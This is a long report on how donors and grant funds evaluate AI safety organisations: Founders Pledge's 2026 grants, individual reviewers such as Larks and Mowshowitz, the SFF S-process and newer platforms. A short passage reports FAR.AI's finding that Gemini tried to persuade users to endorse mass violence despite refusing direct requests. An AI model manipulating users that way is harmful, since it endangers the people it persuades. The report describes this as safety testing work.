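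In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants for work on advanced AI, worth about $1.16 million in total. Its members gave $200,000 of that directly. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) gives the reasons for the grants.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
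| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation tests, also for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results across models |

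Founders Pledge argued that the EU AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, lacked the staff and methods to test for every risk it had to police. Outside groups could supply the tests if somebody paid them before the deadline. Founders Pledge also worried that governments might dismantle the institutions they had built, or that safety groups would get in each other's way. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of organisations each worked out a response separately, and some contradicted one another in public. Future Matters is supposed to fix this lack of coordination.

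FAR.AI has the strongest record of the five. Its researchers showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. After they told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is still an output, but it is a measured change in a widely used product, and more evidence than MIRI's reviewers had in 2016.

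The case for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is harder to check. Founders Pledge argues that defending Britain's AI Security Institute costs far less than rebuilding it. That is probably true, but donors also need a reason to think that polling and newspaper coverage will save the institute.

Founders Pledge gives no cost-effectiveness estimate for any of the five grants and no arguments against making them, while its health fund is supposed to be ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. So the evaluators themselves apply different standards to different causes, and this difference carries over to Giving What We Can's list.

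### National lists and AI companies

Many people give through a group in their own country, often because that makes the donation tax-deductible. These groups were the main respondents to Giving What We Can's 2023 survey. Six of the 16 organisations said they might start to rely on Longview as an evaluator if it received a good review, and only the Happier Lives Institute was named more often.

Some national lists still name individual organisations. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Choose a charity* includes a research organisation that tries to shift AI development towards safe systems, and another that is building a research community for the transition to AI. It also includes groups that are preparing for pandemics or finding ways to feed people after a global disaster. Each organisation is described in one sentence, which tells donors what it does but very little about how well it does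 it.

Giving What We Can, Founders Pledge and Effective Altruism New Zealand do not appear to have listed an AI capabilities laboratory for small donors. Giving What We Can's rules would make this difficult, because a company that raises money from investors doesn't fit its charitable purposes, and a laboratory that builds more powerful AI would struggle to show that it poses no major risk of accidental harm. The closest case is Founders Pledge's smallest AI grant, $63,000 for the EvalEval Coalition. Two of the coalition's three hosts are Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, and EleutherAI, which has trained and released several, but the grant pays for the dashboard.

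## Reviews of AI safety organisations written by individual donors

Within AI safety, Giving What We Can has recommended only funds since 2023. Donors who wanted to choose an organisation themselves could read reviews by other individuals. The reviewers gave their opinions of named organisations, including doubts that the public lists leave out.

### Larks, 2016 to 2021

A donor with a day job, writing under the pseudonym Larks, published the most thorough reviews, one every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared his role to GiveWell's and to that of an analyst who studies companies for investors. In 2018 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody else had tried to do this for AI safety.

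Larks read the papers each organisation had produced that year, judged how good they were, and set them against its budget. This gave a rough idea of average, not marginal, cost-effectiveness. He then estimated how urgently the organisation needed money. In 2018 the formula was

years of reserves = (cash + promised grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed for each year)

He saw little need for reserves of much more than a year's spending, because an organisation with that much has time to raise more, and one with a large reserve no longer has to convince donors that its work is good.

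He counted papers and mostly ignored outreach. He couldn't tell who deserved credit for the growing interest in AI safety, and he thought progress depended on persuading AI researchers. In 2018 he thought that campaigning to the general public about AI policy was probably harmful. He knew that judging organisations by their past output favoured older ones, and he thought new ones should get their money from people who know them well, as start-ups do.

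The 2018 edition included these organisations:

| Organisation | Budget for 2019 | Reserves | Larks's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $4.8 million | 1.5 years | Had published almost nothing that year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $3 million | 2 years | A lot of interesting work |
| Ought, which studied how to break reasoning into small steps | $1 million | Half a year | Hard to judge, since it wasn't focused on publishing papers |
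| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $500,000 | About 7 months | High output for its budget |
| AI Impacts, which studied when advanced AI might arrive | $360,000 | Just over a year | Might become less productive as it grew |

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent about $140,000 in 2018, when only one of its researchers worked full time. It wanted $1.5 million over three years so that all three key staff could work full time. It had $280,000, of which $250,000 had only just arrived. This would last two years at the 2018 rate of spending but less than seven months at the planned rate, so how urgent its need looked depended on whether a donor accepted the plan to grow. Larks thought the plan was fairly low-risk and that the institute was more short of money than most.

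Larks didn't like everything the organisation had written. One paper estimated how worried two thinkers were about AI, then used its authors' own probabilities that each of them was right. Larks pointed out that this more or less guarantees a result that matches the authors' opinion.

MIRI was harder for Larks to evaluate because it had just announced that it would keep most of its results secret unless it saw a specific reason to release them. He did not want donors to push researchers into publishing something dangerous. But an institute that had failed to produce anything, or one that enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, would look the same from outside. Large donors could have read the secret work and vouched for it, but if MIRI had arranged this, it hadn't told him. Open Philanthropy had papers to send to professors when it reviewed MIRI in 2016, but by 2018 an outside donor had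 almost nothing to read.

Larks admired the research of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But Open Philanthropy had just given the institute $13.4 million over three years, and the institute did not reply to his emails about donations. He concluded that it needed good staff more than money, and suggested that readers might apply for a job there.

He treated AI laboratories similarly. He reviewed safety papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside those of the charities and called several of them excellent. But OpenAI had plenty of money, and its safety team was part of a larger organisation, so he thought individual donations would hardly affect the team's work. He therefore didn't have to decide whether a laboratory's safety papers made up for the more powerful AI it was building. He did say, though, that he gave no credit to programmes for "democratising AI", because he thought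 sharing knowledge of how to build very advanced systems was harmful.

### Why Larks stopped

By 2021 much of the research Larks rated most highly came from organisations that he couldn't usefully recommend. Some were companies, some already had enough money, and some disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. Oxford University had temporarily banned the Future of Humanity Institute from raising funds, and the ban also prevented the institute from sharing its finances.

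After six years of comparing organisations, Larks gave his own money that year to the Long-Term Future Fund. He valued its support for individual researchers, and although he thought its public reporting had been weak, he found what it had shared with him privately adequate. His decision therefore rested partly on evidence that his readers couldn't see. He printed the decision in a simple letter-swapping cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first.

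Larks did not write a 2022 edition, though a reader asked for one. The 2021 review describes several problems that probably explain why. The field had grown while Larks had less free time, and he was spending more of that time collecting scattered information and less on analysis. He considered hiring a research assistant. He had also acquired many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not disclose, and he told readers to assume he might have one with every organisation in the review.

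### Mowshowitz's lists

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a list of organisations in 2024 and a longer one a year later. Both drew on applications he had read as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) rates most organisations high, medium or low on his confidence that they are at least a good choice, and on how much money they need. For funding, "low" means that less than about $250,000 would probably be enough, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means that the organisation could use more than that.

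| Organisation | Money needed | Confidence | Reasons he gives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue | High | High | His first choice in any category |
| MIRI | High | High | Worth funding only for donors who share its view of AI |
| AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress | None for now | High | The US vice president read its scenario *AI 2027* |
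| Encode AI, a youth campaign | Medium | High | Achieved a lot with volunteers, but might drift towards other political causes |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | High | Low | Well regarded, but needs a lot of money and may ask governments for too little |

Founders Pledge published no arguments against its 2026 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2025, Mowshowitz had set out several arguments against funding the organisation, including doubts about how much Britain influences other countries.

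Mowshowitz also values different things from Larks. He puts organisations that influence the policies of governments and AI companies near the top, while Larks counted papers and distrusted public campaigns. MIRI now mostly campaigns, so it would probably do badly under Larks's 2018 method, but Mowshowitz has high confidence in it.

Mowshowitz discloses his conflicts of interest. He sits on the board of a charity that used to be Lightcone's parent organisation, his writing appears on LessWrong, and he has long known the people who run the site. He also lists his own policy charity first and jokes that he makes the rules. These disclosures are useful, but readers still can't tell how highly he would rate Lightcone if he didn't know its staff.

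Much of his evidence is private too. He writes, for example, that the Effective Institutions Project helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, and that he has agreed to keep the details confidential. This may well be true, and private work with a company is hard to prove in public. Larks had the same problem with MIRI's secret research, but Mowshowitz had seen some of the evidence and was willing to vouch for it.

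The list includes no negative reviews. If Mowshowitz thinks an organisation is a poor use of extra money, or expects that his honest opinion would not help it, he leaves it out without comment. He also removes any organisation that asks. Others are missing because he didn't know about them or ran out of time, so readers can infer almost nothing from an absence. A low rating is easier to misread as criticism, but he considers even low confidence "high praise" and says most organisations would come nowhere near making the list.

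Mowshowitz had planned a third edition of his list for 2026. In *Giving Tuesday*, published on 1 December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had not had time to update the list and would instead give a shorter account of his top choices.

### Which opportunities are left

Mowshowitz warns small donors about adverse selection, the tendency for what is still on offer to be worse than average because other people have already taken the best. A large funder has probably paid for any project that is obviously good and easy to understand, so if an easily understood project is still short of money, funders may have looked at it and said no. A donor who finds a promising project that lacks funding should therefore ask why. The best answer is that nobody else knows about it, so Mowshowitz advises people to give where they have local knowledge, such as to a researcher whose work they have seen.

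This is good advice for someone who works in AI safety, but most donors don't know any safety researchers. Those who do are likely to be their friends or colleagues, which creates the same conflicts of interest that troubled Larks. The argument also counts against relying on the list, because a published recommendation makes an organisation easier for everyone to find.

He also warns against judging a charity only by what the next dollar will do, a test close to GiveWell's idea of room for more funding. Suppose a charity has an excellent project that costs $1 million and a mediocre one that costs $200,000, and it has raised $1 million. If it pays for the excellent project first, the next dollar will go to the mediocre one. If it pays for the mediocre project first and leaves the excellent one $200,000 short, the next dollar looks very valuable. Donors who apply this test strictly therefore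 favour charities that put their best work at risk over those that fund it first.

Mowshowitz concludes that donors should sometimes support an organisation that could survive without them, give it somewhat more than it needs, and reward good work it has already done. He is right about the incentive, but fungibility is still a good reason to ask GiveWell's question. The warning is most useful to donors who provide a large part of an organisation's income year after year, since the organisation may change its plans to suit them.

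### Donors who start from their own aims

Larks started with what organisations had produced, whereas Michael Dickens, another donor who publishes his reasoning, starts with what he wants to happen and how sure he is that it would be good. In 2024 he thought it 65% likely that money for reducing existential risk did more good than money for other causes, even at the then-current level of funding.

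In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens worries about problems that would remain even if companies learned to make AI do what people want. People might misuse it, humans might gradually lose their influence, or an AI that served humans well might treat animals badly. He thinks a pause in AI development is the best way to handle these problems, though he holds this view weakly. In 2015, the concern about animals made him hesitate to give to any AI safety organisation.

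Under Dickens's approach, a donor has to ask whether an organisation's success would be good before asking how much it has achieved. Suppose a research group friendly to AI laboratories publishes a way to make AI systems more reliable. Larks might have called the paper excellent. A donor who wants a pause would also ask whether more reliable systems would sell better and so speed up AI development, and might decide not to give. Reading more of the group's papers wouldn't settle the two donors' disagreement, which is about the future of AI. When reviewers state their aims and probabilities, readers can see where they disagree with them and choose differently.

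Other donors say much less. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) reports giving $100,000 to Lightcone, largely out of respect for the judgement of Oliver Habryka, who runs it, and $50,000 to a research group, largely out of respect for a researcher's thinking. Backing people with good judgement is reasonable when their projects are hard to assess, but this kind of explanation helps readers only if they already trust the donor or know the people.

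### Why no permanent evaluator emerged

None of these reviewers built an organisation that could carry on without them, although GiveWell had shown since 2007 that donors would use one. One obstacle is the amount of work. By 2021 Larks was covering more than twenty organisations and sending most of them drafts to check, and he still missed things. A reader asked why two editions in a row had left out a line of research that MIRI counted among its most interesting public work of 2020, and Larks agreed that it perhaps belonged there. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round had over 200 applications even after a first filter. Each recommender is supposed to spend 30 hours, but Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that and still felt short of time.

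It is also unclear how much difference a public evaluator would make. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, a June 2026 announcement, notes that a few large funds distribute most of the money for AI safety privately. Those funds have their own staff and don't need a public review to learn about MIRI. Larks had to ask readers to tell him if a review had influenced their giving, and many who praised his work valued it as a guide to the year's research.

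*Regrant up to $600,000 with GiveWiki* describes an early site that ranked AI safety projects by combining the donation records of more than 200 donors with later judgements of how the projects turned out. About 50 donors, with $614,401 to give between them, wanted to use the rankings. The site told other donors that registering their own gifts might redirect some of this money, but probably less than 10% of it (about $61,000). This method saves a lot of work, but it can repeat the mistakes of the donors it copies, especially if they all know the same people.

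Criticism is difficult in a small field. In 2018 Larks complained that AI safety was attracting a considerable amount of weak research, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics". He thought that keeping quiet about it wasted readers' time and might drive good researchers away, but he mostly followed what he called a "non-aggression convention" and did not name the worst work. That year the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers at universities, asked him to delete its section of his review after publication, and he reluctantly complied. He also withdrew his suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. In 2021 he wrote that it would probably have been his second choice.

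A professional evaluator would face the same pressure. Reviewers depend on organisations to share their budgets and private documents, and an organisation that expects a bad review can refuse. Charities have a good reason to cooperate with GiveWell because it directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI safety evaluator would have to earn that influence first.

Relying on a single evaluator also has drawbacks. Mowshowitz worries about donors handing too many decisions to large institutions, including those of effective altruism. If everyone followed one evaluator, its mistakes would affect the whole field, and a good project that it misunderstood might find no support. But without one, each new donor has had to start almost from nothing, often with less time than Larks had. Several independent reviewers who shared basic facts about budgets and staff could avoid both problems.

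### The attempts of 2026

In 2026 a small team began building a public database of AI safety organisations, projects and researchers, together with reviews. *We're building grantmaking.ai* calls it "Crunchbase meets GiveWell", after Crunchbase, a directory of companies and their investors. The team fills in the first profiles from public sources, and the people described can then add details such as how long their money will last and where else they have applied for funding. Experienced reviewers publish their top choices with reasons. The team hopes that a donor with $500,000 could quickly find about 15 projects that several trusted people like and that still need money.

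This would remove much of the work that wore Larks down, but it doesn't replace his judgement of the papers, so the team still has to find reviewers willing to assess them. Its first grant round, worth $1 million, opened in June 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. As an incentive for reviewers, the team set aside $100,000 of that for the best commenters to give away as they chose. It planned to publish all the decisions and most of the contents of the applications, and to give out about $1 million a month if the round went well.

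When the team announced the project, before the grant round opened, it had not decided how to handle negative reviews. Asked about the project's downsides, a team member replied to a commenter that criticism could be a useful signal but might hurt people and projects. One idea was to have an AI system check comments, and another was to show critical ones only to verified funders. Restricting criticism in this way would help those funders, but small donors would again see mainly praise. The team member also worried about popularity contests and about low-quality reviews leading donors to support harmful projects, and said that anyone could opt out of the database. If weak organisations opt out, the database will have the same gaps as Mowshowitz's list.

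Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* describes how funders can use it to follow the advice of evaluators they choose, decide for themselves, or split the cost of a project with others. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, explains that evaluators receive 2% of the money that goes through them. The organisers expected the first round to give out about $20 million. If all of it followed evaluators' advice, they would share about $400,000, which is enough to pay for serious work. Larks had to fit his reviews around a day job, although anonymous donors already funded Mowshowitz to write full time.

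The fee depends on donations, though, so an evaluator who spends a week finding out that a project is bad earns nothing extra for it. The arrangement also adds to the conflicts of interest in a small field, since Mowshowitz can now earn fees through a platform run by the organisation he ranked first in 2025. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can skip applications outside their own areas, which should give them more time for each one they read. They advise people who give at least $100,000 a year, and smaller donors will benefit only if the evaluators publish their reasons.

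## How grant funds and panels choose among AI safety projects

Reviewers such as Larks and Mowshowitz gave donors their opinions, and the donors decided where to give. A grant fund also holds the money, so its judges must decide how much to give each applicant, usually with more applicants than any one judge can study properly. AI safety funds do this in quite different ways, and several of them changed in 2026.

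### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. The average grant was therefore about $42,000. The fund specialised in small, early and speculative projects, and many organisations got their first money from it.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied largely on people who judged grants on the side and spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, such as safety research, AI policy or running an organisation. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, describes this approach in the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (August 2026).

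*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes how the fund ran one grant round. The managers took applications for about a month, then reopened for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. They voted independently before discussing the results to reach a consensus, a sensible precaution because the first or most confident speaker can otherwise sway everyone else. They sent their list to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that handled the money, which checked each grant against its charitable objectives before paying.

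A fund that can't afford every good application has to set a threshold, and an extra donation pays for the projects just below it. Donors can therefore learn more about what their money will buy from borderline cases than from the fund's best successes. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists three LTFF posts on such cases, covering marginal grants and thresholds (August 2023), hypothetical grants the fund narrowly rejected (November 2023), and recent decisions near the boundary (November 2024). The fund also called itself unusually short of money in August 2023, which made the threshold especially important.

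### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets its evaluators support projects without having to agree with one another. Each evaluator, called a "recommender", draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curves normally fall, since an organisation's first $100,000 tends to matter more than its tenth. Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to rely on each. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, everyone then takes turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most.

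In a made-up example, a funder gives two evaluators, Ana and Ben, $200,000 each. They score three projects, none of which can use more than $200,000.

| Where the money would go | Ana's score | Ben's score | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research lab, first $100,000 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Research lab, second $100,000 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Training course, first $100,000 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Training course, second $100,000 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
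| Whistleblower hotline, first $100,000 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Whistleblower hotline, second $100,000 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the lab, which scores 10.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the hotline, which scores 8.
3. More money for the lab would now score 8 with Ana, and the course would score 9, so she gives $100,000 to the course.
4. Ben gives the hotline another $100,000, which scores 7.

The hotline gets half the money, although Ana thinks it is worthless. If Ana and Ben had averaged their scores and funded the four best items, the lab and the course would have received $200,000 each and the hotline nothing. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a project funded, up to the limit of that evaluator's budget. If the funder gave Ana $300,000 to allocate and Ben only $100,000, the hotline would get $100,000 and the lab would get $100,000 more than before.

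Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly about its larger grant to MIRI in 2017, and the S-process makes this reasoning a general rule. The rule suits a field where experts disagree about what would help, because averaging their views tends to favour projects that nobody objects to over projects that somebody thinks are exceptional.

Evaluators can also gain by hiding what they like. Suppose Ben moves first and believes the lab's first $100,000 deserves a 9, above the hotline. If he reports that score, he pays for the lab and the hotline gets $100,000. If he pretends not to care about the lab, Ana pays for it and the hotline gets $200,000. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the same method, described its assumptions as "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

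### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in practice

Applicants to SFF also ask for a "speculation grant", a quick advance that one of 30 to 40 outside "speculators" can approve. Approval guarantees the application a place in the main round, though evaluators can admit other applications. The evaluators then score the proposals, read one another's notes and revise their curves. Tallinn makes the final adjustments. An organisation keeps its advance even if the panel later recommends less. In 2025, for example, speculators had promised the Secure AI Project $520,000 before the panel settled on $383,000.

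The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts total funding for 2025 at $34.33 million, above the $10–20 million the fund had expected to give. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), classes roughly $29 million (86%) of that as AI work and about $2.5 million as biosecurity. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money from other donors.

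There were twelve evaluators, six in the main track and three each in the freedom and fairness tracks. SFF also created an artificial thirteenth evaluator by averaging their curves, and gave it $3.58 million to allocate. The published amounts show how backing from a few evaluators differs from backing from many.

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Averaged evaluator | Total |
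| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA, a biosecurity project | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| PIBBSS, an AI safety research group | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

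MIRI and PIBBSS got almost all their grant money from the three people in the Freedom Track and none from the averaged evaluator, which was the largest source of support for FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Matching pledges explain part of this difference, because MIRI and PIBBSS took most of their money in that form and the algorithm boosted applicants who did.

The funder's view of the evaluators also mattered a great deal. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend $2–4 million each, but they recommended $13.99 million and $1.8 million respectively. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on how much Tallinn came to trust the evaluators who supported it, which applicants could not have known when they applied.

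The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned $10–20 million in grants for the main track alone in 2026, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement*. The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Zach, one of the six main-track evaluators, criticised the round in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), which he published while it was still running. SFF asked evaluators to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating their interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach thinks he read none in full. Like Mowshowitz, he found that the work took much longer than the 30 hours SFF asked for.

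His most serious complaint is that the curves often didn't match what the evaluators meant. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that money beyond the first $1.7 million would do no good at any applicant, and the evaluator changed them after Zach objected. Another evaluator from the round replied that they might be the person described and that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed everything in the post. Matching pledges confused people even more, because SFF explained the details only at the end. The algorithm in the example above works only if Ana and Ben understand how their numbers will affect the result.

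SFF's operators corrected several points, saying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and did divide up the work. They also found four damaged notes in the software's edit log, which partly confirmed Zach's complaint that the software deleted changes. Zach guessed that the grants still achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, called the specific criticisms valid but was more positive overall.

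### Private funds and published reasons

Longview Philanthropy closed its public fund in 2026 but runs private funds for larger donors. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that one of these funds raised $20 million in its first nine months, between December 2024 and September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. The average of about $617,000 per organisation is nearly 15 times the LTFF's average grant. Longview's staff choose the recipients, which work on research, engineering, communications and advocacy, among other things. Longview offers the report on those grants to people considering giving more than $100,000.

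Longview Philanthropy says that keeping the reports private lets it support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Its public fund was stricter, requiring each recipient to have a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors. Longview also asked whether the project would benefit from having many funders, for instance by showing its independence from AI companies. A group that advises officials in confidence might be worth funding but fail the first test.

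Hardly anyone outside Longview can check the reasoning behind its grants. In 2025 its public fund had $1.5 million to spend, about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year. A rich donor can read the private report but probably can't judge a technical project, and the researchers who could judge it may never see the report.

Public criticism of a fund can help donors even when the critics know little about it. One commenter on Longview's post endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which they expected to pay for unfocused work on whether AI systems are conscious. The grantmaker who runs the Digital Sentience Fund replied that its goal was to influence the long-term future, and that building a community of respected researchers was one of the best ways to do so. Neither persuaded the other, but a donor reading the exchange would learn the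 reasoning behind the fund's grants.

The LTFF was unusually open at first but published less as it grew. By the EA Forum's estimates, its April 2019 report takes 47 minutes to read and its August 2019 report 64 minutes, while the one covering May 2023 to March 2024 takes 13. Two reports in between, from May 2021 and August 2023, were also long, but the others were much shorter. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) attributed the change to the larger number of grants and the managers' limited time, and said most future grants would get a single sentence each.

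In a question session that included *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one person asked why the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) choices differed so much from their own. They said they would have funded people who wrote interesting comments on LessWrong, such as the researcher John Wentworth, but that they had little access to private information. The December 2021 report lists $50,000 for Wentworth's research among the most exciting grants of the round. The LTFF had recommended the grant to a private donor instead of paying for it, so even a complete list of the fund's payments would not have included it.

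### Full-time grantmakers or working researchers

In 2026 the LTFF's managers decided to leave. They closed the fund because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected their judgement, so a new team shouldn't inherit the name.

Part of the reason was that the fund was less needed. When it began in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety, but several funders now run large programmes for research, policy and career changes. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

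Parikh also found working inside CEA frustrating. The grants he liked best were often to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy, and these created the most legal work and risk for the charity. Over time he began avoiding grants that would be awkward to make. He considers this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA and describes his objection as a personal preference, not a problem for the new fund. But the new fund also belongs to CEA, which Parikh says is still working on ways to make such grants easier, so the fund may well face the same pressure.

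Parikh's deeper objection is to grantmaking as a full-time job. He argues that people who read applications all day spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so they rarely develop the understanding needed to back good but unfashionable ideas. He thinks spending billions of dollars well depends more on people in the field noticing important things early and acting on them than on having more hours to read applications.

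EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to replace the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation, runs it full time and is hiring an associate. EA Funds thinks its Animal Welfare Fund improved mainly because its head went full time and hired a strong team, and it wants to repeat that with the new fund. The new fund promises quick and reliable replies but won't set a target time until it knows it can meet one. Slow replies were one of the weaknesses Giving What We Can found in the LTFF, and applicants who wait too long may take a safer job instead.

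The new fund started with about $1 million, most of it from the LTFF. Its grants will typically be under $150,000 and rarely over $300,000, and anyone can apply at any time. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. It also expects much more money to reach the field soon, and wants there to be organisations that can use it by then. Parikh advises the new fund and agrees that small grants benefit from full-time staff.

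Judges who serve for a few months have further disadvantages. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026) points out that a permanent foundation can follow an organisation from year to year, offer money in return for a promise, or keep a sensitive grant private. An SFF evaluator has little influence over a recipient, because nobody knows whether that evaluator will have money to give next year. SFF's staff replied in the comments that three to six of the six to twelve evaluators usually return, and that the speculators and paid staff also carry knowledge over.

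A permanent funder can also decide that something should exist and look for people to create it. One commenter cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create molecular biology this way. Another commenter had tried to do the same for reproductive genetics. Each grant took at least days, and often weeks or months, which is hard to justify without a guaranteed budget.

Parikh is probably right that working researchers notice things full-time grantmakers miss, but SFF's experience shows that little of this advantage remains when a reviewer has to get through 200 applications in 30 hours. For small grants, it may be best for full-time staff to handle the applications and ask researchers about the few whose merit depends on a technical question. The Transformative AI Fund could work this way if its staff know whom to ask.

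### Choosing whom to follow

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process for many funders at once. SFF's evaluators compete for Tallinn's trust, while on Lightcone Commons each funder ranks the evaluators separately. For example, a funder might follow the evaluator Alice's recommendations until her next one looks no better than another evaluator Bob's, then follow both. Funders can also rank projects directly or bring their own evaluators.

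When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. The tentative list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If only those two wanted to give a project $300,000, Tallinn would pay $200,000 and Moskovitz $100,000. If Moskovitz wanted it to have $400,000, he would pay the last $100,000 himself. Without such a rule, each might wait for the other to pay, and the project might run out of money.

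Habryka suggests that funders without a trusted evaluator spend about ten hours reading the evaluations and watching the evaluators debate. Choosing projects directly would take them about 50 hours. At the end of a round, everyone approves the final amounts and commits to paying within two months. Anyone who doesn't pay is barred from later rounds.

The platform planned to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026 and then run a round every three months. For projects that can't wait, funders can give chosen people a budget to spend immediately. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to that project goes back into that person's budget. This lets people act quickly without using up their budget if the evaluators later agree with them.

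Funders see each other's priorities and most of the evaluations, and rival evaluators criticise one another's reasoning. Habryka considers this an advantage over a foundation, where colleagues share a reputation and have a reason to present a united front to the person paying. The arrangement should help funders who have time to read the arguments much more than those who only pick a familiar name.

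Nobody on the platform can veto anyone else's grant. In the worked example, Ana thought the hotline was worthless, but even if she had thought it would cause serious harm and scored it at −20, Ben's money would still have gone there. Averaging would at least have counted her objection. This is a weakness in a field where grants can backfire, because with enough independent funders, somebody will probably be too optimistic about a harmful project. Ana can only warn the others on Lightcone Commons and try to persuade them.

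### Hits and measured results

The Transformative AI Fund practises hits-based giving, so EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. The fund plans to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge it by those reports rather than its launch announcement.

Reports on replies, amounts and reasons will be useful, but for a long time they won't show whether the fund picks good projects. Suppose a good fund has one great success in every 50 grants and a mediocre one has one in every 100. The new fund's first $1 million would pay for about 20 grants of $50,000. With 20 grants, the good fund would have a 67% chance of no great successes (0.98²⁰), and the mediocre one an 82% chance (0.99²⁰). Donors could hardly tell the two apart, even if everyone agreed on what counted as a success.

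Giving What We Can checked one old Longview grant against its forecasts, but one grant is far too few to judge a grantmaker by. The 820 grants made by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) are a much better sample. If 2% of a good fund's grants were great successes, and 1% of a mediocre fund's, then over 820 grants the good fund would have about 16 and the mediocre one about eight. EA Funds calls the LTFF "highly impactful" and says that many good organisations started with its money, but its announcement gives no count of how many grants succeeded, failed or made no difference. Donors would learn more from a study that followed up a random sample of grantees, including those who dropped out of the field, than from a list of famous ones.

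Later support from other funders is an easy but unreliable measure of a grant's success, because the judges at different funds often know each other and read the same websites. SFF recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's research in 2025, after the LTFF had supported him early on. That agreement may show that the work is good, or only that the judges share the same tastes. Evaluators could learn more by checking whether other researchers used the work, or whether a government or company changed what it did because of it, and by comparing grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out. The LTFF's records of borderline cases would help with this comparison, because some of the rejected applicants presumably found money elsewhere or did the work unpaid.

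### Conflicts of interest

Judges are especially likely to know the applicants when a fund relies on working researchers. When the LTFF closed, it had about $3.7 million left. About a quarter went to the Transformative AI Fund. The managers kept control of the rest, with some for existing applicants and about $2 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

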